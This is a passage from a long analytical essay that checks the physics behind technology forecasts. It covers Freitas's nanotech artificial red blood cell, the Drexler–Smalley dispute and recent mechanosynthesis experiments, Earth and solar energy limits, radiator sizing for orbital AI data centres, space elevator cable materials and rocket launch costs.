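In *Exploratory Design in Medical Nanotechnology* (1998), Robert Freitas used Drexler's methods to design a replacement for the red blood cell. The device is a hard sphere one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. It would store oxygen as compressed gas at 1,000 atmospheres, and Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells.

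This figure is easy to check. A red blood cell contains about 280 million haemoglobin molecules, each of which carries four oxygen molecules. Its volume is about 90 cubic microns, so when full it holds

$$\frac{4\times 2.8\times10^{8}}{9\times10^{-17}\ \text{m}^3}\approx 1.2\times10^{25}$$

oxygen molecules per cubic metre. At body temperature and 1,000 atmospheres, the simplest gas law gives 2.4 × 10²⁸, which can't be right because it exceeds the density of liquid oxygen. Van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size of the molecules, gives about 1.3 × 10²⁸. A tank that was all oxygen would therefore hold about 1,000 times as much as red blood cells do. Freitas's factor of 236 implies that oxygen fills a little under a quarter of the sphere. The rest is available for the walls, the machinery and a store of carbon dioxide on its way back to the lungs.

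The walls are plausible too. In a thin sphere of radius $r$, a pressure $P$ needs a wall of thickness

$$t=\frac{Pr}{2\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress the material can bear. If flawless diamond can bear 50 billion pascals, half a nanometre of it would hold 1,000 atmospheres in a sphere this size. Freitas wanted a hundredfold safety margin, which raises the thickness to about 50 nanometres and uses up roughly a quarter of the volume.

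The formula also shows that the high capacity doesn't depend on small size, since the wall takes up the same share of a tank of any size. An ordinary steel cylinder of oxygen at 200 atmospheres already holds nearly 400 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, so storing it this densely doesn't require nanotechnology. The difficult part is everything else in the sphere, including pumps that load and unload the gas, sensors, a mechanical computer and an engine that runs on glucose from the blood.

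If Anyone Builds It says that a person with these artificial cells could hold their breath for about four hours. A resting adult uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen gas a minute, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ molecules in four hours. Each cell would hold about 1.5 billion molecules, so the person would need around 10¹⁵ cells, which would take up roughly half a litre. That volume could plausibly be put into a body, but 10¹⁵ is an enormous number of machines to make.

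Compatibility with the body is a weaker part of the case. Freitas assumed that a diamond surface would be harmless, and some medical devices have diamond-like coatings. But a coating on an implant stays in one place, while 10¹⁵ hard particles would pass through every organ. The comparison also leaves out some advantages of real red blood cells. The body makes them from food and replaces them after about four months, and they bend to pass through vessels narrower than themselves. Freitas's design is good evidence that evolution didn't maximise oxygen storage, but the whole device is possible only if all of its untested parts work.

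### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, wrote in Scientific American in 2001 that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive (*Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*). Rintamaki summarises his two objections as fat fingers and sticky fingers. The first is that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there is no room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all, because the fingers are made of atoms too. The second is that the atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

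In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Precise chemistry doesn't require gripping every atom, since enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without doing so. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that a machine relying on them could make only the kinds of things living cells make. Drexler said his factories would use conveyors and arms instead of water.

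The ribosome disproves any general claim that machines can't guide reactions at the scale of atoms. But the ribosome works in water, so it no longer supported Drexler's design once he decided that his machines would work without water. He then needed calculations or experiments on dry tools.

Experiments in 2026 provided some of that evidence. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has made tools out of single molecules. According to Future Timeline (2026), the tool carries a pair of carbon atoms as part of its own structure, rather than picking up a loose atom and trying to drop it. The pair bonds to a silicon surface, and its link to the tool breaks when the tool pulls away.

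Whether the carbon stays on the surface depends on which bond breaks first. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, calculated that the carbon's bonds to the tool's germanium atom and to the silicon surface are almost equally strong, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the others, the carbon stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface, much as Smalley would have expected.

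They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium with carbon, which strengthened the link inside the tool. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left its carbon behind. Chemists can therefore adjust stickiness, which is enough to refute "never" for these reactions.

There is less evidence on fat fingers, because the tools have worked mostly on open, flat surfaces. When the company's researchers built two short carbon chains side by side, the last step succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts, a lower rate than for the earlier steps. They also saw the same unwanted structure more than once, possibly because the tool bonded to the neighbouring chain. Parts of a real machine would be far more crowded than this pair of chains.

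### Heat, water and surface forces

The physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove some sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* he argues that Drexler took the wrong lesson from them. In the warm water of a cell, random thermal motion jostles everything, surfaces attract each other strongly, and the water is so thick at this scale that a moving part stops almost as soon as the push on it ends. Cells use these conditions in two ways that have no counterpart in large machines. Their parts assemble themselves by drifting and sticking together, and many of their machines work by changing shape.

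The obvious objection to Jones is that the motor that turns a bacterium's tail looks like a machine an engineer would build. Chemistry World argues that the motor is striking because it is exceptional, and that it doesn't show that ordinary machinery can be shrunk in general.

Drexler's defenders can answer that his machines would operate in a vacuum, where there is no thick liquid and stiff parts barely move with the heat. This is a good answer for a sealed factory, but it is less convincing for medical robots, which would have to work in the blood and take in molecules from it without letting in anything that jams the machinery. Freitas's artificial cell avoids part of the problem because it drifts with the blood and never has to steer. Its pumps would still have to pick oxygen out of a crowded, sticky liquid, and so far proteins are the only machines that have done anything like that.

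Jones listed six practical obstacles in 2005, and thinks that researchers have made little progress on them since. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle replied to another of Jones's critiques in 2008, under the title *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They acknowledge in the title that the challenges exist, so the two sides differ mainly on whether research can overcome them.

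### The first attempt to build with diamond

People have moved single atoms since 1990, when Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange xenon atoms into letters. In 2003, a team led by Noriaki Oyabu removed and replaced chosen silicon atoms using only mechanical force. These experiments, and the atomic memories built later, showed that a probe could control individual atoms. But they produced flat patterns, and a machine needs three-dimensional parts.

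Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000. According to the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it aimed to build a factory, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn simple gases into diamond-like products. This required diamond mechanosynthesis, a way to assemble the resulting parts, millions of production lines working at once, and software to design it all. By 2007 the group had calculated 65 reaction sequences, using nine tools, that could build diamond and rebuild and recharge the tools.

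The group's timetable had the laboratory work finished by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. The group also suggested that medical robots might arrive "perhaps by the 2020s". It never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

Its only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work in 2008 with five years of funding. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Hardly anyone had clearly imaged the atoms on a diamond surface, so the researchers couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. They switched to silicon and used a probe to flip pairs of atoms back and forth.

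The calculations had not settled the matter either. In 2004 David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool that held two carbon atoms with germanium. The tool failed to leave the atoms on a diamond surface in four of five runs, but it succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation. The group could not have foreseen the problem with the images from either simulation.

How much this failure counts against Drexler depends partly on how hard people tried. The Nanofactory Collaboration values everything its members put in, including donated time, at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The total, about $3.8 million over ten years, is very little for developing a new kind of manufacturing. When a small project runs out of money, that is weak evidence that its goal is impossible. But the group's forecast was still poor,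 because it also depended on getting the money.

Some supporters blame politics for the delay. Works in Progress reports that early plans for America's National Nanotechnology Initiative included building atom by atom, but the programme then redefined its subject as almost anything between 1 and 100 nanometres in size, which let makers of fine powders apply for the money. Jones doubts that this explains much, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career and a quarrel among Americans did not bind researchers in China. He has the better argument, since the loss of American grants could explain a delay only in the United States.

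### Placing carbon on silicon

Papers on building with diamond became rare after 2011, but the work continued in private. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the people involved, says that patent applications replaced papers. Another Somewhereville post, *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, traces the business from Nanofactory Corporation, active by 2008, to its purchase in 2017 by the Canadian Bank Note Company. CBN Nano Technologies, which is part of that company, also receives Canadian government funding. Freitas and Merkle are among CBN Nano Technologies' authors, and their *Nanofactory Roadmap* page lists detailed plans from 2008 to 2010 with release dates of 2025.

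The company's method inverts the ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp needle over a flat sample. Here the moving part is a silicon chip with a flat top, and the sample below is covered in tall, upright tool molecules. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip and can also add atoms to it or remove them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) demonstrated the method by removing a chosen hydrogen atom.

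In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used inverted-mode STM to add carbon to a hydrogen-covered silicon surface in a vacuum at 4 kelvin. They first removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive spot. Then they applied a voltage to strip the protective iodine atom from a tool, which exposed its pair of carbon atoms. They switched the voltage off so that only mechanical force would drive the reaction, and brought the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres. After each step they pulled back and took an image to see whether the carbon had moved across.

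With hydrogen covering the rest of the surface, the carbon pair ended up in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%, whereas on bare silicon only 54% of attempts left their carbon anywhere on the surface. The team drew an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before.

Their most complicated sequence built two of these chains next to each other. Its four steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so the whole sequence should work in about 70% of attempts. If each step works with probability $p$, all $n$ steps work with probability $p^n$. At 93% per step, a structure that takes 100 steps would come out perfect less than once in a thousand attempts. A part that took a billion steps would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 billion per step to have an even chance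 of coming out perfect.

Cells reach roughly that accuracy when they copy DNA, but only because they check each letter and repair mistakes. Biology thus shows that manufacturing with atoms can be highly accurate without nearly perfect chemistry if the machine can find errors and undo them. Blue and colleagues took a small step in this direction by removing stray silicon atoms that an earlier operation had left behind.

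Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* is right that none of this amounts to a molecular assembler. The tools come from ordinary chemistry, and each carries a single load before the researchers move the chip to a fresh molecule. The X contains 18 placed atoms, whereas the Nanofactory Collaboration expects a medical robot of about a micron to contain many billions, a difference of more than eight orders of magnitude. Half a litre of Freitas's artificial cells would require 10¹⁵ such machines. The experiments have nonetheless built a small structure upwards from a surface by mechanically forming carbon bonds at chosen places, which is what critics most doubted could be done.

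### Machines that work as cells do

Researchers who kept to biology's conditions have made faster progress. Drexler's first stage, the design of new proteins, now works well enough that David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for it. The mRNA covid vaccines used the body's ribosomes to make protein, and the tiny fatty particles that delivered the mRNA assembled themselves. Jones counts these particles as soft machines, in contrast to Drexler's hard ones.

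DNA can also serve as a building material. In DNA origami, a designer chooses sequences that make a long strand fold into a planned shape, which works because DNA strands stick only to matching strands. Ned Seeman founded the field, and Jones regards it as a limited version of what Drexler wanted, since a digital file specifies the structure. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a newsletter, reports new design rules that make the folding faster and more reliable. Works in Progress describes a proposed molecular printer, with a frame and moving parts made of DNA, that would join small synthetic molecules into larger products.

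Chemists have made simpler machines too. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel prize in chemistry for work that included molecular motors. David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, carries it to a new position and releases it in response to changes in acidity. The arm moves a few atoms' width. Vast numbers of identical arms work in parallel in a liquid, which probe microscopes can't do, but each arm can make only one movement, and nobody can send one arm different instructions from its neighbours.

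Recent assessments of the field mostly reflect this split. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball recalls the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that nanotechnology would be making almost any physical product by the 2020s, and warns against believing such promises again. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* notes that Drexler expected assemblers within about 30 years of 1986. Bactra's *Nanotechnology* (1995) is a web notebook whose writer once shared these hopes. In an entry added in July 2026, the writer says that even people whom Drexler inspired have ended up with technology that is "wet, stochastic and dirty", and predicts that powerful molecular machines will look more like biology than clockwork.

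That prediction fits the evidence better than Smalley's "never" or Drexler's 30 years. Living cells show that nearly everything the builders of wet machines want to do is possible, including making machines that copy themselves. For dry machines, the evidence consists of experiments with a few dozen atoms on cold silicon and calculations that have held up well on the physics but badly on how long the work would take.

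## Adding up the energy available on Earth and from the Sun

An industry can grow by making better machines or by running more of them. Every machine needs energy, so the energy supply limits how many can run at once, however small or efficient they are. The basic figures are easy to find, because astronomers know the Sun's output very precisely. But these figures set only loose limits, and most of the work is in tightening them.

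### From present use to the whole Sun

People use about 6.2 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, mostly from coal, oil and gas. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives 1.96 × 10¹³ watts, or roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts).

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight 6,371 kilometres in radius, so it intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so its total output is 1,361 watts per square metre times the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

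| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of present use | Kardashev rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,900 | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 20 trillion | 2.06 |

The last column comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 wanted to know what sort of alien radio signals astronomers might detect. He sorted civilisations by the power they could use. Type I used about as much as humanity did at the time, Type II used the whole output of a star, and Type III used the output of a galaxy. Later writers moved Type I up to roughly the sunlight that falls on a planet, and Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale:

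$$K=\frac{\log_{10}P-6}{10}$$

where $P$ is the power in watts. One step on this scale is a factor of ten billion, so a rating of 0.73 sounds much closer to Type II than it is.

The physicist Freeman Dyson had already argued in 1960 that a growing industrial species could, within a few thousand years, surround its star with collectors that capture its whole output. He meant a loose swarm of objects, each in its own orbit, rather than the solid shell many people picture. The swarm would have to release as much energy as it absorbed, so he suggested that astronomers look for stars with a strong infrared glow. Searches have not confirmed any such swarm, so we still have no example to show that industry on the scale of a star is possible. Besides the energy available, a forecaster has to consider whether there is enough matter to build the collectors and how long it would take.

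### How much sunlight people could use

Only part of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reaches the Earth is available to solar panels. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30% of it back to space, and the air absorbs some of the rest. The surface receives about 185 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and most of this light falls on the sea. Ordinary commercial panels turn about 22% of the light they receive into electricity.

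| What people collect | Watts | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches land and sea | 9.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4,800 |
| All the sunlight that reaches land | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,400 |
| Electricity from panels covering all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 310 |
| Electricity from panels covering a tenth of land | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 31 |

A tenth of the land is 15 million square kilometres, about half the area of the world's desert and bare rock. Solar farms leave gaps between rows of panels, so the farms would cover two or three times the area of the panels.

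Better panels would not change this by much. A cell made from one material, such as silicon, can convert at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity, because some of the light has too little energy to free an electron and the rest has more than the cell can use. Stacks of several materials have reached about 47% in the laboratory, under concentrated light. Efficiency could therefore rise by a factor of about two, which matters far less than how much land people are willing to cover.

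Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. That would require converting 63% of the sunlight that reaches the surface, including the oceans, which is more than the best laboratory cells could convert even if they covered the planet. Their estimate is a loose limit, about 100 times the value in the last row of the table.

The table understates how much useful work solar panels could do. Most of the energy people use today is heat from burning fuel, and engines and power stations waste more than half of the heat they use. A joule of electricity can often replace two or three joules of fuel, so panels on a tenth of the land could do perhaps 60 to 90 times as much useful work as the present energy supply.

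### Waste heat on Earth

Fusion power would need far less land than solar panels, and seawater contains enough heavy hydrogen to fuel it for billions of years at the present rate of energy use. But nearly all the energy that people release ends up as heat. Car engines, brakes and computers all warm the air.

Suppose people used 60 times as much energy as now, all of it from fuel or fusion. They would release 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this comes to

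$$\frac{60\times1.96\times10^{13}}{5.1\times10^{14}}\approx 2.3\ \text{watts per square metre}$$

The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps about 2.3 watts per square metre today, and all the long-lived greenhouse gases together trap about 3.5. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warm the Earth by around 3 °C. If the climate responds to waste heat in the same way, 2.3 watts per square metre of waste heat would warm the Earth by about 1.8 °C. Waste heat now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, so it barely affects the global climate, though it warms cities.

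The heat limit is not fixed, because it depends on how much warming people accept and what they do about it. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. People could also cancel 2.3 watts per square metre of heating by reflecting another 0.7% of incoming sunlight back to space. The limit applies only to energy that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface.

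Solar panels mostly use energy that would have become heat anyway. Sunlight that falls on bare ground warms the ground. If a panel is in the way, some of the energy leaves as electricity and becomes heat wherever people use it, but the total stays the same as long as the panel is no darker than the ground beneath. If the panel absorbs a share $a_p$ of the light, the ground would have absorbed $a_g$, and the panel's efficiency is $\eta$, each joule of electricity adds

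$$\frac{a_p-a_g}{\eta}$$

joules of heat. Assume that a panel absorbs 90% of the light and converts 22%. Over dark forest or sea, which also absorb about 90%, it adds almost nothing. Grassland absorbs about 80%, so each joule of electricity adds 0.45 joules of heat. Pale desert absorbs about 65%, and there the figure is 1.1 joules. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines at 40% efficiency would release 2.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

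At 60 times present energy use, such fusion plants would add 2.3 watts of heat per square metre. Solar panels producing the same electricity would add about 0.4 on grassland and 1.1 on pale desert. The panel figures are slightly too high, because clouds and air would have stopped some of the light reflected by the bare ground from escaping. Solar power clearly adds less heat, but its advantage is smallest in pale deserts, where people are most likely to find room for panels.

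Satellites that collected sunlight and beamed the power down would add energy to the Earth, so they would face the same heat limit as fusion. A computer in orbit avoids this limit because it sends down only data and releases its heat into space, but it has to do so without air or water to cool it.

### How large a radiator has to be

In a vacuum, a machine can lose heat steadily only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the most that a surface can radiate: $\sigma T^4$ watts per square metre, where $T$ is its temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A computer turns practically all of its power $P$ into heat, so to keep a steady temperature it needs a radiating surface of at least

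$$A\ge\frac{P}{\sigma T^4}$$

A flat panel radiates from both faces, which halves the size of the panel. The table shows the least area for a 120-kilowatt computer.

| Radiator temperature | Most heat per square metre of surface | Surface needed | Panel needed, using both faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 459 watts | 261 m² | 131 m² |
| 60 °C | 697 watts | 172 m² | 86 m² |
| 100 °C | 1,098 watts | 109 m² | 55 m² |

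Real radiators need more area than the table shows because no coating is perfect and because they absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. The area can be smaller than the table shows only if the radiator runs hotter. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so going from 27 °C to 100 °C cuts the area by more than half, although chips leak more current and fail sooner when they are hot.

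The same law set the size of Dyson's swarm. If the collectors formed a complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun and radiated only outwards, they would need a temperature of about 120 °C to radiate away the Sun's whole output. At twice that distance, where Dyson put them, they would need only 5 °C.

The Earth's heat limit eventually becomes severe. The Earth radiates an average of about 240 watts per square metre, as a surface at 255 kelvin would. A fusion industry using 1,000 times as much energy as people do now would add 38 watts per square metre. To radiate that much more, the planet would have to warm by nearly 10 °C, and effects such as extra water vapour would warm it further.

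### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers in orbit, mainly because electricity and land for data centres are getting harder to find. The satellites would follow the line between day and night, where they would almost always be in sunlight. In the right orbit, a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground, according to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. The figures above give a similar ratio, since 1,361 watts is 7.4 times the ground average of 185.

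SpaceX has the largest plans. Early in 2026 it asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites, about 70 times the roughly 14,000 active satellites that Scientific American counts in orbit. Blue Origin then proposed 51,600 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*).

According to SpaceX's web page *Starmind*, the company's first satellite model for the project, AI1, will be 70 metres across and run a computer that draws 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at its peak. That is about as much power as one rack of AI chips draws on the ground. Replacing a data centre that draws a gigawatt would take more than 8,000 such satellites.

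Quartz (2026) gives the solar panels' output as 150 kilowatts, at 250 watts per square metre, so they must cover 600 square metres. The radiators cover up to 110 square metres, according to Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026). The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature they need to shed the heat. If 110 square metres is the area of one face and both faces radiate perfectly, the radiators have to be at 40 °C on average and 58 °C at the peak. With a realistic coating and infrared radiation from the Earth, the temperatures rise to about 56 °C and 73 °C, which is hot for a cooling system but possible. If 110 square metres is the total for both faces, even perfect radiators would have to be at 99 °C on average and 121 °C at the peak, which is too hot for ordinary chips. The design is therefore plausible if the figure is for one face, but with little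 room to spare.

SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites* (2026) had reported a larger design by October 2026. If the computer turned all 250 kilowatts into heat, perfect two-sided radiators at 40 °C would have to cover about 230 square metres.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described cooling as a matter of pointing a radiator away from the Sun, towards space at three kelvin, according to The Next Web. Pointing it away from the Sun helps, because the radiator then absorbs less sunlight. But however cold space is, a radiator at 300 kelvin can lose at most 459 watts per square metre. Facing a sky at three kelvin, it already loses heat at almost exactly that rate, because the sky returns only a hundred-millionth of the heat the radiator gives off.

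The consultancy Forrester argues the opposite in *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition*, that the area needed for radiators could limit orbital computing more than launch capacity does. Area alone is a weak reason to think so, because AI1's solar panels are more than five times as large as its radiators, and dividing the computers among many satellites doesn't increase the total radiator area.

Weight is a better reason. SpaceX says AI1 provides 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies that the whole satellite weighs about two tonnes. The International Space Station's six main radiators weigh about 6.7 tonnes and can get rid of 70 kilowatts of heat. At the same weight per square metre, AI1's radiators would weigh about 1.6 tonnes, leaving less than half a tonne for the computer, the solar panels and everything else. The station's radiators date from the 1990s and had to be tough enough to last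 for decades, so lighter ones are possible, but nobody has flown any that match SpaceX's figures at this size. In February 2026, the company's target was even higher, at about 100 kilowatts per tonne (SatNews, 2026).

Chips have more room for improvement than radiators or solar panels. A better radiator at a fixed temperature can save only the share lost to imperfect coatings and stray heat. Solar panels made from a single material could produce at most about 1.8 times AI1's 250 watts per square metre. Chips of the present kind might eventually do about 260 times as much arithmetic per joule, which would let the same panels and radiators support about 260 times as much computing.

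### What has flown so far

Only very small computers have been tried in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and ran an AI model on it. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026. *Google’s first orbital data center is in orbit* (Lemire, 2026) gives the satellite's solar power as one kilowatt. At the end of the month, Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* that the satellite had answered its first query.

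The chips on Google's satellite can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). This limit comes from the satellite's cooling system, not from physics. A perfect two-sided panel of 1.1 square metres at 27 °C could radiate a kilowatt continuously. The radiators are already among the satellite's heaviest parts, and AI1 would have to radiate more than 100 times as much heat without stopping.

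Larger tests are due soon. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. Nvidia has designed a 72-chip computer called Kyber Galaxy for SpaceX's satellites that is a third the size and weight of the ground version, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* that the computer should launch in 2027, although SpaceX had earlier told investors to expect its first AI satellites as early as 2028.

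Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Travis Beals, who leads Google's project, told NPR that he expects it to take more than five. Beals's estimate is more credible, because neither Google nor Musk's company has yet shown that it can cool a full-size computer in orbit, and both still need launches to get cheaper.

### How far low orbits can go

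In its application, SpaceX calls the million satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", Fortune (2026) reports. At 120 kilowatts each, they would use 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts. That would power an enormous amount of computing, but it is only 0.6% of the energy people use now. The Sun's output is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times what the satellites would use. Adding them would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's scale by less than 0.001.

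Adding more satellites in the same orbits could not close that gap. A complete sphere of collectors 600 kilometres above the ground would intercept only 20% more sunlight than the Earth does. At 2,000 kilometres, the highest altitude in SpaceX's application, it would intercept 73% more. Either sphere would leave the Earth in the dark, because most of the light it collected would otherwise have reached the planet. Low orbits therefore offer about as much energy as the sunlight falling on the Earth.

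Davidson and colleagues attribute a further billionfold increase to solar power in space. That increase requires collectors in orbit around the Sun. A signal from a collector on the far side of the Earth's orbit would take more than 16 minutes to reach Earth, so computers there could not answer questions from Earth quickly, however much power they had.

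## Checking whether very large structures and industries could be built

The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use, but that doesn't mean anyone could build the machines to collect it. A structure on that scale might break under its own weight or cost too much to launch, and the industry making its parts might grow too slowly to finish it.

### The strength of a long cable

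The top of a hanging cable has to hold up everything below it, so a cable that is too long snaps under its own weight. The greatest length it can reach is its breaking length:

$$L_b=\frac{\sigma}{\rho g}$$

where $\sigma$ is the material's strength (the most force it can bear per unit of area), $\rho$ is its density and $g$ is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Thickness makes no difference, because a cable with twice the cross-section is twice as strong but also twice as heavy. Strong steel wire can bear about 2 gigapascals (billion newtons per square metre) and has a density of 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre, so its breaking length is 26 kilometres.

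A space elevator would need far more. It would be a cable from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where an object orbits once a day and so stays above the same spot. The outer end would swing round with the Earth and keep the cable taut, and vehicles could climb it without rockets. Gassend (2024), in *Exponential Tethers for Accelerated Space Elevator Deployment*, calculates that a cable of even thickness would need a strength of 63 gigapascals at a density of 1,300 kilograms per cubic metre. That is a breaking length of 4,940 kilometres, much less than 36,000 because gravity weakens with height and the Earth's rotation carries part of the load.

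A weaker material could work if the cable were thicker higher up, where the load is greater. For every part to bear the same stress, the cross-section at geostationary height has to exceed the cross-section at the ground by a factor of

$$e^{\,4940/L_b}$$

with $L_b$ in kilometres. The best carbon fibre has a strength of about 8 gigapascals, according to a talk reported by Whole Community News (2026). Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, should reach at least 100 gigapascals if they have no flaws. *Innovation and Research for Space Elevators* gives 130 gigapascals for graphene, the same sheet laid flat. For a real nanotube material, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Superstrong Carbon Nanotube Yarns by Developing Multiscale Bundle Structures*, report a yarn with a strength of 5.5 million joules per kilogram, which is strength divided by density.

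| Material | Breaking length | Cross-section at geostationary height compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Strong steel wire | 26 km | more than 10⁸² times |
| Best carbon fibre | 450 km | about 50,000 times |
| Nanotube yarn (Cho and colleagues) | 560 km | about 7,000 times |
| Flawless graphene | 5,800 km | 2.4 times |
| Flawless nanotubes | 7,800 km | 1.9 times |

These figures include no safety margin. Loading the cable to only half its strength squares the number in the last column, which raises it to 3.5 for flawless nanotubes and to about 3 billion for carbon fibre. A carbon-fibre elevator is therefore physically possible, but nobody could afford to build one.

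Short nanotubes already come close to their ideal strength. *Mechanical Properties of Twisted Carbon Nanotube Bundles with Carbon Linkers* cites bundles several centimetres long that reached 80 gigapascals, which would be enough for a space elevator. But an elevator is about a billion times longer, and Cho and colleagues' yarn has only a fourteenth of the breaking length of flawless tubes. *A Meta‐Analysis of Conductive and Strong Carbon Nanotube Materials* explains that nanotube materials usually fail because the tubes slide past each other, not because the tubes break. Chemical links between tubes would help, and the best arrangement reached 60 gigapascals in simulations. Graphene has a similar problem. The International Space Elevator Consortium, which promotes space elevators, reports that graphene gets weaker as layers are added.

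A cable that thickened tenfold would need a breaking length of about 2,100 kilometres, roughly four times that of the yarn, before any safety margin. That gap is modest compared with those for chips or memory, and carbon bonds are strong enough to close it. But the whole cable would fail if any stretch of it were too weak, and *On the Strength of the Carbon Nanotube-Based Space Elevator Cable* finds in simulations that longer ropes are weaker for this reason.

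*The Spaceline* (2019) proposes a different design, a cable that hangs from the Moon towards the Earth without touching the ground. Most of the cable would be in weak gravity, so existing fibres such as Kevlar would be strong enough. Travellers would still need a rocket to reach the lower end.

### The cost of reaching orbit

An object has to move at 7.7 kilometres a second to stay in orbit 400 kilometres up. At that speed, each kilogram has 29 megajoules of kinetic energy, and lifting it to that height takes nearly 4 more. The total of 33 megajoules is 9.2 kilowatt-hours, or about a dollar's worth of electricity.

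In 2025 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 rocket launch for about $70 million. With a full load of 17.5 tonnes, that comes to $4,000 per kilogram, more than 4,000 times the cost of the energy. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium put the figure closer to $1,000 per kilogram around 2020, which may be nearer to SpaceX's own cost than to the price customers pay.

Part of this gap is permanent, because a rocket has to carry its propellant and burn some of it to lift the rest. The rocket equation gives the ratio of the starting mass $m_0$ to the final mass $m_1$:

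$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=e^{\,\Delta v/v_e}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in speed the rocket must provide, about 9.4 kilometres a second including losses to air resistance and gravity, and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. Hydrogen and oxygen, the best chemical propellants in regular use, give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second and a mass ratio of 8. A rocket therefore burns at least 7 kilograms of propellant for every kilogram that reaches orbit, and much of what reaches orbit is the rocket itself. Falcon 9, which burns kerosene, uses about 30 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram of cargo. The kerosene contains over ten times the minimum energy needed to put the cargo in orbit, and the propellant costs around $15 per kilogram of cargo.

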